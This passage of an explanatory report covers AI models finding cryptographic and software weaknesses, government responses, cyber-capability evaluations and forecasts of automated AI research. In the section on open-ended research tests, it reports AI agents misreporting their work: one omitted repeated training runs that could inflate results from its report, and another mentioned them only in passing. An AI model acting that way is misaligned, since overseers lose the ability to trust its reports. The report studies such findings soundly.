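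The Active Site trial gives some support to each side. Its designers expected novices to struggle to grow cells, because people usually learn sterile technique and how to recognise healthy cells from a mentor. More than half of the participants without AI succeeded in eight weeks with no teacher, much as Jia and colleagues would predict. But only about 6% of all participants completed the three central tasks, even though they were given everything they needed in the laboratory.

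The number of biology graduates is a weaker argument than it first appears, because most of them learned with help from teachers and colleagues. But the novice trials leave out these graduates, who may get much more from a model's specialist knowledge than novices would.

Automated laboratories could further reduce the need for manual skill, as SecureBio's robot did for one procedure. Users would still need equipment and materials, and someone would still have to notice when a result makes no sense. Anyone using a commercial laboratory would also have to get past its checks, and anyone who bought a robot would have to install and maintain it. The published trials supplied the materials or asked only for a written plan, so they provide no evidence on whether AI helps people acquire what they need.

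## What happened when AI found weaknesses in cryptography and software?

In 2026, AI models found mathematical weaknesses in several encryption methods, including some that protect the internet today. This is the fullest public case so far of automated research producing dual-use knowledge. US and British officials say there is no immediate threat, but the US government told the operators of its most sensitive networks to replace their encryption sooner and, according to press reports, asked AI companies to stop looking for more weaknesses. AI models have also found errors in much ordinary software. Attackers could use those errors sooner than the encryption weaknesses, but companies have more practice at repairing them.

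### What encryption protects

When someone logs in to a bank's website, encryption scrambles the password so that anyone who intercepts it sees nonsense. Phone calls, chats, Wi-Fi networks, cars and city power grids also depend on encryption (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). The browser first checks that it has reached the real bank by using a digital signature, a mathematical seal that only the bank can produce but anyone can check. The browser and the bank then agree on a secret key, which they use to scramble and unscramble everything they send. A method in which both sides hold the same key is called a symmetric cipher. The most widely used is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted in 2001.

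Public-key cryptography lets two people agree on a secret over an open network, even if an eavesdropper sees every message. It relies on calculations that are easy to do and very hard to undo. RSA, one of the oldest public-key systems, uses multiplication. It is easy to multiply 61 by 53 and get 3,233, but it takes longer to start with 3,233 and find 61 and 53. When the two starting numbers have hundreds of digits, no published method lets an ordinary computer find them in a useful amount of time. Elliptic-curve cryptography, which is also very common, uses a different calculation that is similarly hard to undo.

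Nobody has proved that these calculations are as hard to undo as they seem. People trust them because mathematicians have spent decades looking for a good enough shortcut without finding one. In September, Pimpale argued in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) that AI might find one.

A mathematical weakness is a shortcut of this kind. Many are harmless in practice, because an attack that used to take a billion years and now takes a million is still useless. An update can fix a programming error, which does not put other programs that use the same cipher at risk. A flaw in the cipher itself affects every program that uses it, and the remedy is usually a longer key or a different cipher.

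A cipher can also become less safe without any new mathematics, as computers get faster and people write better software for attacking it. In 2020, researchers found the two prime numbers that had been multiplied to make an RSA number 829 bits (binary digits) long. Websites normally use RSA numbers of at least 2,048 bits, which are far harder to break. AI agents could make ciphers weaken faster by doing tedious engineering that few people have the time or skill for.

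### Why publication helps both sides

Publishing a weakness in a cipher shows attackers a new way to attack it. It also shows defenders what they need to replace, and lets other mathematicians check whether the result is right and can be extended. Which side gains more depends largely on how widely the cipher is used. Attackers have no target if nobody uses it, and its designers can drop it. But if millions of devices rely on the cipher, attackers can start at once, while defenders need years to replace it everywhere.

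Replacing a cipher also can't protect messages that someone has already copied. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warned in an advisory that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt it later (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Suppose a rival copied the detergent company's encrypted files in 2024 and learned to read them in 2032. The enzyme recipe might be worthless by then, but a patient's medical history or a spy's identity copied at the same time would still be sensitive.

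### Claude's findings in July

On July 28, Anthropic published two results from Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had announced in April but not released to the public. One was a flaw in HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was a candidate in a NIST competition. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the flaw. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the model found, developed and checked an attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the estimated work needed to recover a secret key from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers intended, which would remove much of its appeal.

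The other result concerned a weakened form of AES. The full cipher scrambles a message in ten rounds, and researchers often study versions with fewer rounds to estimate its safety margin. Mythos Preview improved the best known attack on a seven-round version by a factor of 200 to 800, which took about a week and also cost roughly $100,000. The attack is still far too demanding for anyone to carry out, and it doesn't work on full AES. Neither result affected any system in use.

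The model had little human help. The researcher who worked on HAWK had a background in theoretical computer science but did not specialise in that branch of cryptography, and mostly gave advice about organising the work. On AES, the model's initial answer was that there was nothing to find because the cipher was so well studied. A researcher told it to look for new ideas, then sent only three more substantive prompts over three days. With the model's help, non-specialists obtained results that specialists had missed.

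Checking the work was slower, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that the AES attack was correct. The HAWK attack was easier to confirm because a computer could run it from start to finish. Anthropic had sent it to HAWK's designers in June, and The Hacker News (2026) reported that the designers confirmed the finding and withdrew HAWK from the competition on July 29. The decision to publish was easy because HAWK had no users to protect.

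Anthropic warned that the next decision might be harder. A year earlier, language models could not break even very basic ciphers, and many ciphers in use have had much less scrutiny than AES. The company asked academics, governments and industry to consider what researchers should do if a model found a weakness with immediate consequences. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), AI companies and the US government had been discussing this problem privately since the summer.

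### The official warnings of December

On November 30, Anthropic published new findings about structured lattices, the mathematics behind two of the standards meant to replace RSA. It said the work had no practical consequences for existing systems but reduced its long-term confidence in that mathematics. Two days later the NSA issued its advisory, which was about a separate discovery, although many people assumed it was about Anthropic's research. Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the separate discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms already in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

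On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In the joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), the companies said they had promptly told the US government, which had referred to these findings on December 2.

The official bodies and companies described the urgency rather differently:

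| Who and when | Immediate danger | What to do, and by when |
|---|---|---|
| NSA, December 2 | A "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information | Operators of national security systems should "immediately accelerate" their move to new encryption |
| NSA and two other US agencies, December 2 | No "immediate and widespread threat" | Industry should upgrade quickly |
| Eight technology companies, December 2 | No details | Everyone should move "as soon as possible" |
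| NCSC, December 3 | "No immediate threat" | Keep to the existing timetable, with the highest-priority systems finished by the end of 2030 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, December 5 | No immediate threat to the public | Their own systems will move by the first half of 2027 |

*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) sets the two American statements side by side. They can be reconciled. Replacing encryption takes years and adversaries are already storing messages, so an agency can believe that no encryption will break this month and still want people to start replacing it. The statements also had different audiences. The NSA was addressing the operators of classified and military networks, whose secrets may need to last for decades. Whitehouse, whose audience included the general public, said that people should not worry about their bank accounts and that any threat would remain a matter for national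 security.

The companies' own timetable is harder to explain. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish several years from now, and they know more about the discoveries than almost anyone. They may be hurrying because of what they expect their next models to find. Young companies with modern software may also be able to move fast more easily than a power station or a ministry can.

### What nobody has disclosed

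The US government has not said which algorithms are affected, how much weaker they are, or how much computing power an attack would need. Whitehouse declined to say whether the threat involved quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI have not said whether they found the same weaknesses, and are not publishing their methods or exact dates.

Outsiders have had to guess from hints. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was at risk (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). But the NSA suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that can't upgrade yet, which would be odd advice if RSA were completely broken. VandeHei reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.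 Experts interviewed in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had broken modern encryption, but still advised businesses to move quickly.

### Did the NSA ask for a pause?

On December 3, *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency had made the request weeks earlier and wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated with it. VandeHei adds that Google had made similar but less extensive disclosures, and that it is unclear whether all the companies paused.

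Later accounts conflict over whether the NSA imposed a pause. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) cites a Reuters report of December 6 that the NSA had already imposed a halt and was proposing rules for future research. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that on December 8 the NSA disputed the reports of a pause and said it was not slowing AI. In their joint statement, the companies announced no pause and defended testing models for cryptographic ability before release.

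### Withhold the findings, or stop looking?

The case for withholding an attack method is strongest when millions of people already use the cipher. Defenders cannot replace the cipher in a few months, and publishing the method would let others attack it in the meantime. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have restricted access to their findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

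A pause would go further, on the theory that discoveries can't be stolen before they are made. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work and use it to advance its own. A pause might also give defenders more time before the next discovery.

Shafi Goldwasser, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts much of the case for withholding but rejects a slowdown. She supports careful disclosure when a discovery could threaten systems in use, and closer coordination between companies, security agencies and researchers (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). But she argues that modern cryptography owes much of its strength to decades of open attempts to break it, and that no one can assume mathematical discoveries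 will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If American companies stopped looking, an adversary might find the same weaknesses and tell nobody. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject, although her argument does not depend on it.

Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, also thinks a halt would be unwise and would not work. He wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them talk, and he wants NIST rather than the NSA to speak publicly for the government. One reason is that the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it may benefit from keeping some weaknesses secret. He thinks the US process for weighing secrecy against public safety favours secrecy.

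People disagree about a pause because they disagree about how soon someone else could make the same discoveries. The July results cost about $100,000 each and did not require a specialist, so money and expertise may not be much of a barrier to anyone with a sufficiently capable model. If rivals will have such models within months, a pause would gain little time and leave defenders knowing less. If theft is the more likely route, it makes more sense to continue with a small team and better security, which is closer than a complete stop to what the NSA reportedly asked for.

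Secrecy also causes problems. A small team has fewer people who can find mistakes, and checking can take a long time, as it did with the AES result. The public also has to act on warnings that it can't assess. Anthropic avoided some of these problems with its lattice research by sharing the results with the government and a group of outside cryptographers before publishing them. That is much easier to do with a theoretical attack than with one that works on a system people are using.

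### Why replacements were ready

Governments had been preparing for quantum computers, which could in principle solve certain problems far faster than ordinary machines. In 1994, the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could break RSA, and the same approach works against elliptic curves. Nobody has built one that large, but NIST invited proposals for replacements in 2016, and researchers spent years trying to break them. They broke several, including one called SIKE, which took an hour on a laptop. In August 2024, NIST published its first three standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption and signatures designed to withstand quantum computers. CipherWatch's *NSA's January 2027 PQC Deadline Is Nine Months Away* (2026) describes this as the end of a decade of work.

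The new standards help against the AI discoveries because they use different mathematics, and Anthropic and OpenAI say the standards do not share the same weaknesses. This was partly luck, because the planners were worried about quantum computers and AI happened to find weaknesses in some of the cryptography they already wanted to replace. *'This isn't over'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Prince told *Fortune* AI may turn out to be the more important reason for the change. If AI had weakened something that had no replacement design, standardising a replacement would have added about eight years before anyone could start to install it. Better models might help designers work faster, but people would still want time to attack a new standard before they trusted it.

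AI can also attack the replacements. Two of the three new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on the structured lattices that Anthropic studied in November. Goldwasser says that the attack would need a quantum computer with astronomical resources, and that the research did not improve known attacks by ordinary computers on the main lattice-based systems. *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the NCSC advised organisations to keep to their plans. Still, organisations may have to replace their encryption more than once. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes growing interest in "crypto-agility", which means knowing where an organisation uses each cipher and being able to change it without disrupting everything else.

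### How much migration remains

Whitehouse said post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 per cent of UK internet traffic. People who use reputable online services and let their devices update automatically will get it without doing anything. The 70 per cent figure probably makes the overall transition look easier than it is, because a few large websites and browsers account for much of the traffic. Old industrial equipment carries very little traffic but may be impossible to update. CipherWatch wrote in April 2026 that most organisations had not listed the cryptography they use.

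In June, President Trump signed an executive order that brought forward the deadlines for the US government's most important systems. They must use post-quantum methods for agreeing on keys by the end of 2030 and for digital signatures by the end of 2031, according to Ars Technica's *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto* (2026). Matishak and Martin report that agencies have until 2035 to finish the rest of the migration. OMB's *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026), a memorandum from the White House budget office, directs agencies to decide which systems to move first and to write a plan. The memorandum does not cover national security systems, for which the NSA requires new purchases to be quantum-resistant from January 1, 2027. Google has set a 2029 target for its own migration.

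In its summary of the executive order, the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) justifies the order by the threat from quantum computers, so the government appears to have set these dates before it took full account of the AI discoveries. The government has not published the facts needed to judge whether the dates are still early enough. Whitehouse said the discovery should at least end the argument that organisations can wait because a powerful quantum computer may never arrive.

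### Flaws in ordinary software

Most attackers don't need to break a cipher, because they can look for mistakes in the programs around it. In April, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview could find and exploit vulnerabilities (errors an attacker can use) in almost every piece of software the company tested it on, including several major collections of encryption code. One error had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. People could already find such flaws, but few had the skill, and they worked slowly. When a model can search many programs at once, the hard part becomes checking and fixing everything it finds. By July, Anthropic said that people following the usual procedures were struggling to keep up.

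The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported in its independent study *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) that Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of expert-level security puzzles. No model could complete any of these puzzles before April 2025. AISI also tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. The model completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. AISI cautioned that the simulated network had no active defenders, so the results do not establish that the model could defeat a well-protected company.

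Anthropic decided not to release Mythos Preview to the public. It made this decision because of the model's cyber abilities, though its safety policy did not require it, according to Rathod's (2026) summary of the model's documentation. Anthropic instead gave the model to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. This is an example of managed access, which means giving a sensitive model only to vetted users. The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to about 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, and offered up to $100 million in free use.

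The aim was for defenders to find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. This is more promising for software than for cryptography, because a company can often repair a software error within days or weeks. But the advantage lasts only until other developers catch up, and the repairs protect only the people who install them. A hospital can't benefit from updates if the manufacturer no longer supports its old scanner. In November, NCSC's *Cyber chief* warned that the UK could face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, and blamed long underinvestment in technology for leaving organisations exposed.

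### How fast cyber capability is growing

AISI has tried to measure the trend by the length of the tasks a model can complete without help, defined as the time a human expert would need for them. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling roughly every eight months. If a model can do one-hour tasks now and the trend continues, its successors should be able to do eight-hour tasks in two years.

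This does not mean that the number of cyberattacks, or the damage they do, doubles every eight months. Attackers still need access to a capable model, a target and a way to profit, and defenders can use the same models. The measure also depends on which tasks the testers choose and how often a model must succeed for them to count a task as complete. A model that finishes a 20-hour attack in three of ten attempts is not reliable at that length, but an attacker who can retry may not need it to be.

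The estimate also predates Mythos Preview, so it may understate the recent pace. In NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (June 2026), the agencies of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand said they expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations within months, not years.

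## How soon could AI carry out research on its own?

Forecasts of when AI could do researchers' work range from 2027 to about 2050, partly because forecasters are predicting different events. Measurements from 2026 suggest that AI is speeding up research at one leading company, and perhaps at others. But AI agents still do poorly on open-ended AI research in published tests, and laboratory science may take longer to automate.

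Three developments could happen years apart: AI automating AI research, AI automating other sciences, and a model gaining a specific dangerous capability. Writers often combine them into one forecast. Claude found the flaw in HAWK before any company had automated its own research, and a company that automates AI research in 2028 might still wait years for a system that can run a virology laboratory. AISI's eight-month doubling time for cyber tasks is a trend in one capability, so it can't be used to predict when AI will be able to work as a scientist.

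### How METR measures the length of tasks

The best-known trend in AI forecasting comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR proposed rating a model by the length of the tasks it can do. METR first times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software. It then has the model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

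chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Because task length is measured in human time, a model with a 12-hour horizon may finish a 12-hour task much sooner, but it will fail at half of such tasks. If b is 1, it succeeds at least 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of up to three hours.

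METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an updated set of tasks implied about tenfold growth a year, or a doubling in less than four months. The same analysis forecasts that the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, once a training method behind the recent gains takes up a large share of spending on computing.

The measure has become less precise as models have improved. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours within weeks, and that the prediction already looked much too low. But the 95 per cent interval for that model was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long they would take a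 person.

Equal steps on the chart may not be equally hard, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

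### How a simple model gets to 99 per cent

In February 2026, METR researcher Thomas Kwa published *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. His model doesn't use time horizons, which he suspects are too poorly defined for the purpose. In a more complex model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changing one assumption about how time horizons grow could move the predicted date for the automation of coding from 2028 to 2049.

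Kwa's model is a feedback loop. Better AI can do more of the research tasks, which leaves people more time for each of the remaining ones. Research then goes faster and produces better AI. The share of tasks that AI can do, f, follows an S-shaped curve:

f = 1 / (1 + (E/CS)^v)

C is the amount of computing power and S is how efficiently software uses it, so C times S is "effective compute". E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly further gains turn into automation. Software efficiency then improves at the rate

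dS/dt = (L/(1−f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

where L is the number of human researchers. At 50 per cent automation, people have twice as much time for each remaining task, and at 99 per cent they have a hundred times as much. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and computing power help, and β sets how much harder software becomes to improve as researchers use up the easy gains. At the middle of Kwa's ranges, a hundredfold increase in labour speeds up research only about 2.6 times, because researchers also need computing power for their experiments.

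A rough calculation gives nearly the same date as the full model. Kwa assumes that in January 2026 AI could do between 25 and 50 per cent of AI research tasks, and that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold. At the middle value of v, going from 37.5 to 99 per cent requires about two million times as much effective compute. At that rate, this takes a little under six years, which gives late 2031. Kwa's simulations also include slower growth in computing power after 2029 and faster research as a result of automation, and their median date is in 2032.

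The result depends most on v and β. The rough calculation gives a date of early 2029 at the fast end of Kwa's range for v and 2034 at the slow end. Kwa calls the inputs educated guesses and built the model in about 15 hours. The model is also hard to test on past data, because AI did very little AI research before 2025.

The model makes some deliberately cautious assumptions, such as that automation never quite reaches 100 per cent and that AI never gains a separate, superhuman talent for choosing what to research. Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. But those exceptions cover much of what sceptics expect, including the possibility that AI companies run out of useful ways to use more computing power.

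It is also unclear what would count as 99 per cent of AI research. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* lists more than sixty tasks that AI companies do and rates how far AI automates each one on a scale from 0 to 5. A different list could give a different percentage, and the last 1 per cent might include deciding what the company should work on.

### What the companies' own figures show

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23 per cent in March. Success varied greatly by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

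Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses these figures and similar ones from Google to argue that popular forecasts greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. Extrapolating METR's chart suggests that by September 2026 the best models could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80 per cent success. OpenAI's internal estimate implies a real horizon of about 12 minutes and Google's about 9 minutes, so the extrapolated figure is 133 and 177 times higher. When Naam compares the same models on both measures, the gaps shrink to 33 and 41 times.

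The twelve-minute figure and a success rate of nearly half on two-to-four-hour tasks can both be true if success falls slowly as tasks get longer. In that case, many failures have little to do with task length. Some of the tasks may have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. Naam's comparison also relies on converting general benchmark scores into time horizons, which adds uncertainty.

Google DeepMind has given differing accounts of how much AI is speeding up the lab's progress. In October it reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed an unusually good score for its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview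 published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). The October statement deserves more weight because it was backed by data, although things may have changed since Google collected the data.

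The strongest evidence of a speed-up comes from Anthropic, where a small METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the underlying estimate at 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the team is confident that growth in computing power for training does not explain the acceleration.

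The estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models, and it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis. Outsiders can't check it properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

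OpenAI's figures don't contradict this assessment, because an agent that can't finish a project alone may still make its user much faster. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in the full eight hours. The pilot covered only one task, which was easy to score.

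### Tests of open-ended research

Automating AI research completely would require AI to find good ideas as well as carry out other people's. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test of this by the research group Epoch AI. The group chose a recently published training method that two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen. It gave each model a strong existing method to start from and 3,000 hours on specialised processors, but no internet access, and asked the model to invent something better.

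Neither model came close to matching the published method's gain. Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of it on a generous reading, but also slowed training. After Owen and Bye adjusted for that and left out gains that came from rerunning the test, the figure fell to 15 per cent. Fable's method didn't help at all. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance, and their records show that they recognised this. Sol left the reruns out of its report, and Fable mentioned them only in passing. People would have to check such work carefully, which would take up some of the time that automation saves.

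Newer models that had probably seen the published paper in training failed to match it fully, so carrying out an idea also remains difficult. However, Owen and Bye describe recent progress as exceptionally fast and have tested only one discovery so far. Human researchers also fail at most attempts to invent something on demand.

In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues reported similar results in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents two research questions that other researchers had studied but not yet published on. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, but they support the argument in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that most tests cover narrow tasks with checkable answers and provide little evidence about the rest of research.

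METR's measurements have begun to include tasks that require judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated these measurements in November. One new task was to design a test of AI that METR's staff would find useful. No model produced one, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

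Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, makes a similar distinction in the newsletter Import AI. Clark is very confident that AI will keep getting much better at engineering but finds little evidence so far that it can produce insights that change a whole field.

### The dated forecasts

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, whose *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. The update defines this roughly as the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers and fire the human ones than have the world's best human team and no AI.

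Company leaders also give early dates. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields could come as early as 2026, or could take much longer. OpenAI has set a target date for an automated AI researcher. Anthropic asked its staff for their expectations in *The AI expectations gap* (2026).

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explained that he had changed his forecast, largely because of the speed of AI's progress in mathematics. Two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a more cautious forecast on Patel's podcast, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. A panel of experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) gave the latest dates, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts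 and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

| Forecaster | Event | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a goal) |
| Patel | AI matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Kwa | AI automates over 99% of AI research | 2032 (median) |
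| Lifland and colleagues | AI can do all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Anthropic staff | AI capable of a Nobel-level discovery | 91% expect it by 2030 |
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion yields AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 (median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (median expert), 2047 (median superforecaster), if it happens this century |

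The panel's dates are late partly because its definition is demanding. AI could automate AI research, chemistry and cryptography and still not meet the definition if it fell short in one occupation. The institute also polled the panel in April and May, before METR's assessment of Anthropic and much of the year's progress in mathematics.

The AI Futures forecast has the opposite weakness, because it relies heavily on one assessment. If Anthropic's progress is running at 1.9 times the old pace and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone would raise the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. The forecasters extrapolated from that figure and from Anthropic's own data in several ways, mostly getting dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. These methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement adds less support than it seems to. Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive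 forecast put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4 per cent. The surprise could mean that automation is coming sooner, or that the model or METR's estimate is wrong.

The group's dates have also changed a lot. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model had. Less than a year later, the group moved its forecasts earlier again. Changing a forecast in response to evidence is reasonable, but changes of several years make any single date a poor basis for a plan.

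### Why experts disagree, and may go on disagreeing

Georgetown's CSET brought together AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts in July 2025 to discuss automated AI research. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, found that participants often talked past one another because they had different pictures of how automation works:

- **Explosion:** AI does a growing share of the research, each improvement speeds up the next, and the obstacles soon give way.
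- **Fizzle:** AI does a growing share, but each further improvement takes so much more effort that progress levels off.
- **Bottleneck:** AI automates some tasks completely, and the tasks it can't do limit the overall pace.
- **Expanding pie:** AI automates today's tasks, and further progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do.

The bottleneck argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science. If AI does 90 per cent of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, the whole job goes only ten times faster. Kwa's model uses the same formula but reaches a dramatic result because in it the automated share keeps rising towards 100 per cent. The disagreement is largely about whether that share stops rising, which past data can't settle.

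New evidence may not settle the disagreement either, because, as Toner and colleagues observe, each side can explain away results that seem to favour the other. When models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, sceptics saw a lack of general intelligence, while people who expected rapid progress blamed poor software tools that someone would soon fix. When AI automates more tasks, those who expect rapid progress see the start of an acceleration, while sceptics reply that AI is doing the easily defined tasks first and will run into the hard ones sooner. METR's assessment of Anthropic is open to both readings, since it found faster progress mainly on tasks with clear answers.

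The most useful evidence may also come late. Toner and colleagues rank AI research tasks from engineering, through experiments and ideas, to strategy. They knew of no benchmarks for ideas or strategy, and progress in these areas may barely show until shortly before full automation. Newer tests from METR and Epoch AI begin to fill this gap, but companies still hold most of the relevant data. In a review for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill find that the debate about an intelligence explosion relies on weaker data than most people realise, and they recommend experiments as the best way to improve that data.

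### Why laboratory science may lag

Even fully automating AI research would not immediately automate biology. In mathematics and code, answers can be checked automatically, which speeds up discoveries and also makes models easier to train, because developers train them partly by rewarding correct answers. This is harder with laboratory results, which may take weeks.

Many experiments also have to happen one after another. Suppose the detergent company needs ten two-week rounds of testing to perfect its enzyme, and each design depends on the previous result. The project would take 20 weeks even if an AI model planned every round in a second. A thousand robots could test more designs per round, but they couldn't start round two before round one finished. AI would shorten the project by needing fewer rounds, replacing some of them with simulations, or making each round quicker.

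Toner and colleagues identify two further conditions. One is "sample efficiency", meaning how much a system can learn from a little data. A system that learns a new laboratory technique from five examples would spread quickly into other sciences, while one that needs fifty thousand would spread only after someone had collected them. The other is access to "last-mile" data, the detailed records of how a particular job is done. AI companies have plenty of these records for AI research, because they do it themselves, but far fewer for virology or drug manufacturing.

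Some of the workshop's participants thought it obvious that AI good enough to automate AI research would succeed at most other things too. If those who disagreed are right, large effects elsewhere would lag behind automation inside AI companies. None of the forecasts in the table gives a separate date for laboratory science, and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel considered only mainly non-physical occupations.

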